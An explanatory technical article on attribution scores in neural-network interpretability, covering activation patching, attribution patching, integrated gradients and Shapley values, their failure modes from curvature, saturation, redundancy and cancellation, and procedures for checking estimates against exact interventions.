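# Attribution scores in interpretability: how relying on them fails and how to check them against ground truth

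## What attribution scores are and where interpretability work uses them

An attribution score is a number that estimates how much one part of a neural network, or of its input, contributed to an output. Suppose a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher can compute a score for the word "Eiffel", for a single neuron halfway through the model, or for some of the model's weights. A high score means that the part probably mattered for "Paris". Researchers use these scores in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They have to study this empirically because no one writes a network's weights by hand. Training adjusts the weights, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs come out right.

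An attribution score is usually an estimate of how much a network's output would change if one part were removed or replaced. To measure the change directly, researchers remove the part or swap something else in for it, then run the network again and record how the output changed. Removing a component, wholly or partly, is called ablation. Researchers use estimates because direct measurement takes a lot of compute.

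### Inputs, components and parameters

Input features are the pixels of an image or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text. A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can score or remove, such as a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another. A component's activations are the values it takes on a given input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores for inputs and scores for components were developed in separate research communities but rely on the same techniques: perturbing something, taking a gradient, or fitting a linear approximation.

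A model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed once training ends. A single weight rarely means much alone, so researchers score larger pieces. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from, and estimates the effect of each head's or neuron's share of that difference. Other researchers split all of a network's weights into a sum of vectors called parameter components, each meant to implement one mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends that idea from toy networks to a whole language model.

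One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers score sparse autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up fixed directions, each scaled by its number in the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and either penalises non-zero entries or permits only the few largest. Each entry, together with its direction, is a feature, and people label it by looking at the texts that activate it ("mentions of Paris"). Features tend to mix fewer unrelated things than neurons do, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) lists faults including significant reconstruction errors and the tendency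 of larger autoencoders to split one feature into ever finer ones. Because of the reconstruction errors, some of what the model computes may not appear in any feature that a researcher could score.

### The price of measuring exactly

Ablating one component takes one run of the network, so a full sweep needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs further.

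Testing every component by removing it on its own can still miss some that matter. Two components may be redundant, so that removing either one leaves the output unchanged but removing both ruins it. Catching every such case means testing every combination, and n components have 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 components and about 10³⁰ for 100. Braun and colleagues use estimates instead for this reason.

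### Five definitions

Activation patching is the usual form of exact measurement inside a language model. It needs two prompts: a clean one that shows the behaviour ("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of") and a contrasting one that calls for a different answer ("The Colosseum is in the city of"). It also needs one number that captures the behaviour, often the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Write F for that number on the clean prompt, a for the component's activation there, and a′ for its activation on the contrasting prompt. The researcher puts a′ in place of a, lets the rest of the network recompute, and takes the difference:

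activation patching = F(a′) − F(a)

A large negative value means the output depended on the information the component carried. Many researchers patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the contrasting one, so scores in different papers differ in sign and sometimes in what they measure.

Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from a gradient, the rate at which F changes when a changes slightly:

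attribution patching = (a′ − a) × ∂F/∂a, with the gradient taken at a

(When a is a vector, the product is a dot product.) The formula treats the network as linear between a and a′. It is attractive because it needs little compute. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts.

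Gradient times input is the older counterpart for input features. For feature i of an input x to a network f,

gradient × input = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value and the sign reversed. The signs differ because patching measures how the output changes when the value is removed, whereas gradient times input measures what the feature contributes by being present.

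Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, replaces the single gradient with an average. The user picks a baseline b, a reference input such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight path from b to x:

integrated gradients = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over about 20 to 300 points, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), and using more points takes more computation. The scores satisfy a property called completeness, which means that they add up to f(x) − f(b), the change in output between baseline and input.

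Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S have their real values and the others sit at the baseline. With d features in all,

Shapley valueᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

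The factorials in the formula average over every order in which the features could be added one at a time, so the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in output when i is added. It also satisfies completeness. Exact computation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP in practice samples or approximates. SHAP also usually averages v over a data distribution instead of using one fixed baseline.

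### A model on which they all agree

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a two-input example in which a linear model predicts an investor's capital after ten years:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The investor puts $100,000 into the first asset and $1,000 into the second, so C = $115,000. We take zero as the baseline and treat x₁ and x₂ as two components whose activations a researcher can patch. Patching x₁ to zero changes C by −105,000, leaving it at 10,000. The gradient for x₁ is 1.05 everywhere, so attribution patching also gives (0 − 100,000) × 1.05 = −105,000, and averaging the gradient along a path doesn't change the result. For the Shapley value, adding x₁ raises C by 105,000 whether it is added first (from 0 to 105,000) or second (from 10,000 to 115,000).

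| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −105,000 | −10,000 |
| Attribution patching | −105,000 | −10,000 |
| Gradient × input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Shapley value | 105,000 | 10,000 |

The paper prints 1,000 for the second asset, but this is an error because the total is only correct with 10,000. Apart from the sign convention, the five methods agree. The bare gradient does not belong in the table. Its values, 1.05 and 10, rank the assets in the opposite order because it measures what one more dollar would earn, regardless of how many dollars are already there.

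The methods agree only if they share a baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the input and its average. If the average investor put in $80,000 and $1,000, the SHAP values become 21,000 and 0. Patching and integrated gradients give the same magnitudes if they use that average as the baseline. Gradient times input still gives 105,000 and 10,000 because its baseline is always zero.

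Ancona and colleagues call a method sensitive at n if the scores of any n features sum to the change in output from removing all n together. They also prove that the methods they study, which include gradient times input, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal, meet this condition for every n if and only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods all give the same scores. A very shallow network that classified film reviews by sentiment was close enough to linear that all the methods agreed on it.

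A small change to the model can make these methods disagree. Let f = x², with x = 3 and a baseline of zero. Patching gives −9, the true change. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching gives −18, twice the true change, and gradient times input overstates the effect by the same factor. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 9, the correct size. The errors come from the curvature of f. Curvature can also make the gradient-based estimates too small, most damagingly under saturation, where the gradient is almost zero although a large change in the input would affect the output.

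Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so patching gives −1 for each. The two effects sum to −2, even though setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 1. Attribution patching gives the same scores here, so it double counts too. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input ½. These scores differ without any of them being wrong, because the inputs interact and "how much did x₁ contribute?" has more than one reasonable meaning. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients scores to 0 and 1 for the same model and input.

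Real networks have a lot of both curvature and interaction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Four uses

Researchers most often use attribution scores for screening. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the usual method as a sweep of the whole model with a fast approximation, followed by direct interventions on a short list. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the size of their attribution-patching score, then patch them directly from the top down. This removes components with inflated scores. Scores that are far too low are more worrying, because those components sit near the bottom of the list and never get patched. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining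 components to bound how much the sweep could have missed.

Researchers also use attribution scores to decide which edges belong in a circuit, a small subnetwork that they claim carries out some behaviour. They draw the circuit as a graph, with components as nodes and edges showing the influence of one component on the next. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score these edges by attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses two newer methods. One averages gradients between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does, and the other replaces the gradient with a differently propagated signal. Large-scale circuit tracing similarly scores edges between sparse autoencoder features, and the resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. A wrong score puts a wrong edge in the published figure, but anyone with access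 to the model can check the figure by ablating its parts and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

The other two uses put the score inside training. One is selection: at each step the procedure scores all the components, keeps the highest few and trains those to do the job, as in Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, the method of Braun and colleagues for finding parameter components. The other makes the score a term in the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

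total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty on the scores

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A developer might penalise an image classifier for high scores on the background, hoping that it will learn to use the object instead. Braun and colleagues mention a version of their method that penalises large scores for parameter components, so that few are active at once.

Errors do more harm in these two uses. A wrong score in screening wastes a run or leads a researcher to overlook a component, but it leaves the model unchanged. In training, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) acts on the score at every step, for thousands of steps, and nobody inspects the result in between. If a score used for selection misses a component that the network needs, the procedure leaves that component out and trains the others to produce the output without it. Braun and colleagues expect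 this training to raise the scores of the selected components on that data, so an early mistake can become harder to correct. When the loss includes a penalty based on the score, the optimiser can lower the penalty by changing the score without changing what the network relies on, if that is easier.

The errors in attribution patching do not look random enough to mostly cancel over a long training run. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with exact effects in several language models. It found that many components' errors on a single prompt share one sign, and that a given component tends to be wrong in the same way from prompt to prompt. These measurements were made in finished models, so applying them to training is an inference. But if an optimiser meets the same bias on every example, averaging over examples will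 not remove it.

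## Choosing the causal quantity that a score should match

An attribution score can be wrong only relative to the quantity it was meant to equal. For a component inside a network, the obvious candidate is a causal effect, which is the change in output that a specified intervention produces. But every component has many causal effects, depending on what the researcher replaces it with, whether other components are replaced at the same time, and which output the researcher measures. The phrase "the importance of this attention head" refers to a specific number only once the researcher has made all three choices.

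### What replaces the component

The simplest replacement is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it but acknowledges that the choice is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on every input and later layers rely on that constant. Replacing it with zero may severely degrade the output, while replacing it with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 5. Both measurements are correct, because the later layers need the neuron's output even though it carries no information about the input.

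*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six replacements for a component's value. They include zero, the mean, the component's value on some other input, and the constant that reduces the model's performance least. With this last choice, called optimal ablation, a component's score counts only the loss in performance that no constant could have avoided.

In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a contrasting prompt, so the choice of that prompt determines what the score measures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the language of the text. The Italian prompt may miss factual recall, because the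 model may recall the fact in the same way in both languages. A component that produces the same output on both prompts scores zero, even if the model's answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer patching to zero or mean ablation in most situations, because it isolates one difference at a time and tends to keep activations closer to those that normally occur in the network.

The choice of replacement also affects which circuit a researcher finds. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain good performance. Its explanation is that all components read from and write to a shared stream of activations, so zeroing an irrelevant component can give later, relevant ones inputs unlike those they normally receive. In *Circuit Compositions*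 (2024), which studies models that edit strings, zero and mean ablation gave closely matching results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. A researcher who has tried only one replacement therefore can't assume that the other would give similar results.

### Removing components singly or together

Suppose components A and B both equal 1 and the replacement value is 0. In one model, the output is y = A OR B, which is 1 if either component is 1. In another, it is y = A − B, which is 0 when both components are 1. The table gives the Shapley values and the change in output for each intervention.

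| Measurement | y = A OR B | y = A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A alone | 0 | −1 |
| Remove B alone | 0 | +1 |
| Remove both | −1 | 0 |
| Remove both, then restore A | +1 | +1 |
| Remove both, then restore B | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | −1 |

In the OR model, removing A alone has no effect because B keeps the output at 1, so A can be deleted if everything else stays in place. But adding the zeros for A and B doesn't give the effect of deleting both, which drops the output to 0. Someone who wants to switch a behaviour off needs to measure the effect of removing both components together. The restoration figures show that either component is enough on its own. The Shapley value of ½ is the average of what A adds when it arrives first (1) and second (0). It divides the credit for the total fairly, but no removal in the table changes the output by ½, so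 a researcher can't check it with a single ablation.

In the subtraction model, removing either component alone changes the output, but removing both together does not, because their strong effects have opposite signs and cancel. A researcher who removed them only as a pair would miss both effects. Because the model is linear, each component's Shapley value equals the change in output from removing it alone, with the sign reversed. These values correctly sum to zero, so reporting only the sum would also hide both effects.

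Language models contain versions of both cases. Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification, in which the model has to continue "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda report that when researchers ablate one of these heads, backup heads that were not copying the name before partly take over. They cite a measurement in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ranking heads by removing them one at a time would credit the original head with only about 30% of its ordinary contribution.

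*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a starker case. One set of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained about 70% of the full model's accuracy when every other head was zeroed. Zeroing just that set lowered accuracy by only about 6%. The paper attributes this either to other heads being able to do the same work, or to interfering heads having been removed when the others were zeroed.

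Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked systematically for OR relations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by comparing two directions of patching. Noising patches from the contrasting run into the clean one and shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising patches the other way and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising misses redundant components, and denoising misses components that work only in combination, as with A AND B. Chen and colleagues labelled an edge OR if denoising found it and noising did not, and then confirmed that removing one such edge barely changed the output. The labelling rule partly guarantees that result. The sources of the edges are more informative. Edges entering an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same known function, as one would expect of backups,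 while edges entering an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

Redundancy also makes published circuits less repeatable. Chen and colleagues found that when a search method keeps one of two interchangeable edges, its choice can depend on search order or random starting values. Since nobody can test every combination of edges in a large model, a researcher has to say in advance which sets of edges to remove together.

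Cancellation is harder to handle, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it an unsolved problem. They describe heads that consistently make the right answer less likely, so that removing them improves performance. A circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can then match the full model's performance and look complete.

### Which output to measure

Patching results also depend on the number used to measure the behaviour. Language models convert their raw scores for possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit of the right one. If the two logits were equal before, the probability of the right answer rises from 50% to 88%. If the right answer's logit was already 4 higher, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. The component changes the logit by the same amount in both cases, but it changes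 the probability by 38 percentage points in the first and under 2 in the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, for example the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Accuracy and rank are worse for exploration because they change only when the answer crosses a threshold. In their test on GPT-2 medium with the Eiffel Tower prompt, the rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15 and did not reflect the other changes. But the logit difference ignores any component that raises the logits of two candidate names, such as "Mary" and "John", equally, so it misses the heads that make the model predict a name in the first place. It can also rise misleadingly when a patch merely damages the model, because in a run on the contrasting prompt the model strongly favours the wrong answer and the damage lowers that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing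 several measures, which takes little extra compute once the runs exist, and checking the logit of each answer separately.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All the quantities so far come from running the model. A common alternative is to ask people which parts of the input matter and grade an attribution by how well it matches their answers. This measures plausibility, which is agreement with what humans think the model should use, rather than faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computes.

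*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts disease from X-rays and may be using a watermark on the image. Suppose that it is, and that a radiologist has outlined the diseased tissue on each X-ray. A faithful attribution would highlight the watermark and score poorly against the outline, while one that highlighted the tissue would score well and hide the fault. The outline can't serve as ground truth for what the network uses, because the radiologist drew it without consulting the model and it would be identical for a network that did examine the tissue. Developers also use such annotations in training losses, which makes more sense because the outline marks what the model ought to use.

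"Faithfulness" also has narrower meanings. In circuit research, including work by Chen and colleagues, a circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's output when the rest of the model is ablated. A circuit that keeps only one input to an OR gate can pass this test, so a faithful circuit may still omit part of the mechanism.

### Why a score may not reveal what a small change would do

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can learn from popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They considered whether a model's output goes up, goes down or stays the same when one feature of an input x moves by up to some distance δ and the other features stay fixed. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to choose between two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling".

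The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear here if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. The theorem also requires the baseline to put some weight on values outside the small neighbourhood of x, as an all-black image normally does. Finally, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near x and are simple and piecewise linear elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, meet this last condition at moderate size.

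The proof works by altering the model where the user isn't looking. Take a model with one input, x = 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.2. Let f rise through f(1) = 1 near the input, and let g fall through g(1) = 1. Between 0 and 0.8 both functions can bend freely, so let both have the value 1 at the baseline. Completeness then fixes the score:

score = f(1) − f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0, and likewise for g

The rising model and the falling model get the same score. If both functions instead have the value 3 at the baseline, both get a score of −2, even though one of them is rising. Any score can therefore occur whether the model is rising or falling. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because one can build a model that uses only the feature in question.

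The formal conclusion concerns two rates. Sensitivity is the chance that the user detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that the user correctly rules it out when it is absent, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any rule based on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model meets the theorem's bound exactly. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee better than guessing, but it does not show that the scores are noise for every network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misdescribes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is wrong because integrated gradients and SHAP have both.

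Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks. The simplest is deciding whether the output responds to a very small change in a feature. The plain gradient does this perfectly if the neighbourhood is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail. The second is recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some quantity. The third is finding spurious features, as with the watermark.

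One test of whether the worst case matters in practice trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and measured their true local behaviour by moving one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh because its features were single pixels, and few people use an attribution map to ask about one pixel.

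*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs data lying on a ring and a function that depends on feature 1, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero at every data point. The usual version of SHAP mixes feature values from different examples, so it evaluates the function at points off the ring, where the paper chose the function's values to make feature 1's contributions cancel. The case is artificial, but it shows that a function can depend on a feature whose SHAP value is zero on all the data. Another version of SHAP avoids impossible combinations by averaging only over inputs consistent with the known features, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite work in which it gives large scores to irrelevant features.

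Their remedy is to define the task and then query the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, change the feature many times and look. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user cares about a response of size ε within a distance δ, then n random queries give perfect specificity and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity over 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

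In the one-input example, replacing the input with its baseline changes the output by exactly the score, f(1) − f(0), with the sign reversed. The score is misleading only as a measure of the effect of small changes. A researcher who wants to know the effect of full replacement can measure it exactly for a single component with activation patching.

### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking of features that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking orders features by their scores in the model, and a stable one applies to every model the training procedure might produce. Complete here means only that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair.

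When features are correlated, a ranking of their importance cannot be complete, stable across training runs and faithful to each model. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information about loan applicants. One training run may yield a model that scores income higher, and another an equally good model that scores the ratio higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. The proof has been checked by computer. In an experiment with 20 models trained on each of 77 public datasets, 68% of the datasets had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%.

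The theorem doesn't apply to one fixed network. Its proof requires two models that disagree, and with a single model, any ranking meets the stability condition trivially. Sorting that model's scores then gives a ranking that meets all three conditions, provided there are no ties. Caraker and colleagues accept this. They list a training procedure that yields only one model as one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and say that a single-model ranking "faithfully reflects that specific model". Their result undermines using one model's ranking to support claims about the data, or about models trained in the same way.

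They propose averaging SHAP values over about 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This suits a scientist looking for predictors of a disease, but it would not help someone investigating a particular deployed model, whose behaviour doesn't depend on how retrained versions would behave. Their definition of faithfulness also takes the scores as given, so a ranking can satisfy it perfectly even when the scores misrepresent the model.

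### What defenders reply

One reply to the critics is that the limit lies in the setup rather than the methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. SHAP fails this test for arbitrary decision trees but passes if the tree's depth is limited. Gradients fail for arbitrary differentiable functions but pass if the slopes and curvature are bounded. So a score can be informative if it comes with evidence that the model is simple or smooth. But people mostly want explanations for models that are neither. Jessica (2023), in *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it*, reported this complaint from a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of the 2025 paper, who said that SHAP provably does the right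 thing for models that add up separate effects of each feature, but that those models were already easy to read.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) instead tries to repair the scores. It accepts that existing SHAP scores can mislead, but argues that the problem is how SHAP applies Shapley values, and proposes a new definition. A practitioner's essay, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, accepts much of the criticism as guidance for research but argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use a method until its target has a perfect definition. This position is reasonable for a first look at a model, when a bad lead wastes an afternoon. It is weaker when a training procedure uses a score to decide what to keep, or when the score is the only evidence that a model ignores some feature. A user can also state which intervention's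 effect the score is supposed to predict without having a perfect definition of importance.

### A specification to write first

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that authors should report theirs alongside the scores. For work on components inside a model, the choices can be listed in half a page. The example below is for a researcher studying how a language model recalls the locations of landmarks. It includes restoring attention heads as well as removing them, because redundant heads may have a visible effect only when restored.

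| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which attention heads does the model use to name the right city? |
| Model | One trained model, with no claim about retrained copies |
| Inputs | 200 prompts of the form "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" |
| Component | The output of each attention head at the last token |
| Replacement | The same head's output on a matching prompt about a landmark in another city |
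| Single or joint | Remove each head alone, restore each head alone, then remove all the selected heads together |
| Output | Logit of the right city minus logit of the other city, with both logits also recorded separately |
| Direct check | Patch the 20 highest-scoring heads and 20 random others, and state beforehand how large an error is acceptable |

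## Comparing gradient-based scores with exact interventions

Once researchers have specified the causal effect that a score should match, checking the score mostly requires compute. They patch a few components exactly and use the scores' errors on those components to judge how far to trust the other scores.

1. Score every component by attribution patching, using the prompts and the output measure in the specification.
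2. Patch two groups exactly: the components with the highest scores, and a sample of the others that covers the whole range of scores. Zhang and colleagues sort components by the size of their scores, divide them into eight equal groups and draw the same number from each.
3. Report the correlation between estimated and exact effects, the size of the errors and the mistakes in the ranking. List the false negatives, which are components with a large effect and a low score.
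4. If the errors follow a pattern, correct the scores and test the correction on components that played no part in fitting it. If they don't, discard the scores and patch exactly, with fewer components or prompts if necessary.

Correlation is not enough, because it stays the same if every score doubles. It can also stay high despite a handful of false negatives among thousands of correct scores. A random sample can miss these too. If 10 out of 10,000 components have wrongly low scores, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Kramár and colleagues test more components per run by patching random groups of them together, then compare the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. The bound assumes that the components'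 effects roughly add up.

### Where the error comes from

Write δ for a′ − a, the change that the patch makes to the activation. Taylor's theorem expands the effect of the patch around the original activation:

F(a + δ) − F(a) = δF′(a) + ½δ²F″(a) + remainder

F′ is the slope of F, and F″ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The first term is the attribution-patching estimate, so the other two terms are its error. For small patches, the curvature term scales with δ² and the remainder with δ³. When a is a vector, the curvature term becomes ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F.

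Consider the function F(a) = sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Patching a from 6 to −6 gives δ = −12.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.995 |
| First-order estimate (slope only) | −0.030 |
| Curvature term | −0.177 |
| Second-order estimate (slope and curvature) | −0.206 |

The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate misses 97% of the change. Saturation causes this error, since the gradient is taken where the curve is flat but the patch moves the input across the steep part.

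Zhang and Wang proposed a warning signal for such cases in June 2026. Their reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |½δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇F|

A high value marks an unreliable estimate, despite the name. A value near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate by as much as the estimate itself. In the sigmoid example the score is about 6, which correctly flags the failure, but adding the curvature term doesn't fix it. The corrected estimate is −0.206, only about a fifth of the true change, because the curvature at an input of 6 carries little information about the steep middle of the curve.

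Splitting the patch into smaller steps and recomputing the slope and curvature at the start of each works better if there are enough steps. Two steps of −6 give −1.56, which overshoots badly because the second step starts at the steepest point. Five steps of −2.4 give −0.991.

The sigmoid example resembles what happens in attention. An attention head compares a query at one position with keys at other positions, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues note that when a single key varies, its weight follows a sigmoid. A head that puts 99.75% of its attention on one token is at a = 6 on that curve. The gradient there is so small that the key appears to hardly matter, although replacing it could shift the head's attention entirely to other tokens.

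### Cancellation and zero gradients

Attribution patching can also fail when every part of the network is only slightly nonlinear. A component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can have opposite signs and nearly cancel. If the direct effect is −1.0 and the indirect effect is +0.9, the true total is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about −0.001, a hundred times too small. Kramár and colleagues found such false negatives among the neurons of Pythia-12B, an open language model. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total.

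A third failure occurs when researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the output measure, which compares the model's original predictions with its predictions after the patch. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched model is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids the problem by using measures such as the logit difference. With the divergence, the reliability score would involve division by zero, so Zhang and Wang treat it as infinite, and their procedure flags the component.

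### Poor estimates and good circuits

In an early check, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared estimated and exact effects for the edges of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions (the docstring task). The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in exact effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which suggests that attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the worst outliers, the paper moved the activations gradually from the clean value to the contrasting one. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. This is the reverse of the sigmoid example, where the curve starts flat.

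Yet the same attribution patching estimates recovered circuits better, on average over three tasks, than ACDC, a search that works through the network and removes edges whose exact patching effect is small. Researchers had previously worked out the circuits by hand, and the paper graded both methods on how well they separated the edges in those circuits from all the other edges. Attribution patching did best on two tasks, and ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence did best on the third.

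The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. R² penalises errors in size, but circuit recovery only requires circuit edges to rank above the rest. An edge with an exact effect of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.9 lowers R² but still ends up in the circuit. On indirect object identification, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Circuit recovery was also judged against a hand-found circuit rather than exact effects. The paper acknowledges that such circuits are imperfect, which is one reason why others test on models with built-in circuits. ACDC keeps or removes edges in sequence, so it can do worse than a simple ranking even though each of its measurements is exact.

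A circuit can contain most of the right components and still perform poorly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) took the smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification. With everything else ablated, this circuit recovered 0% of the model's performance. The equivalent circuit for a task about comparing years recovered 51%. In a grammar task, the attribution-patching circuit closely matched the exact-patching circuit but performed poorly, probably because it omitted a crucial edge from the input to the first layer of neurons. A single false negative can therefore matter more than the overall match, and readers cannot detect this from the match alone.

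### Recomputing attention exactly

Kramár and colleagues built a method called AtP* to reduce false negatives from saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it stops approximating the softmax. It substitutes the contrasting prompt's query or key, computes the new attention weights exactly, and uses the gradient only for what follows:

estimate = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · ∂F/∂(attention weights)

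In the sigmoid example, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025. The estimate is then exact if the rest of the network is linear. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

To handle cancellation, AtP* runs the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the direct effect is not cancelled. In the example above, that run gives −1.0 instead of −0.001, so the average is no longer close to zero.

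Kramár and colleagues tested components in order from the highest estimate down, and judged each method by how many runs it would take to find the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, including patching components in blocks, and AtP* improved on it. For attention in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. Blocking layers mainly helped with a few neurons that the plain method had ranked far too low. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

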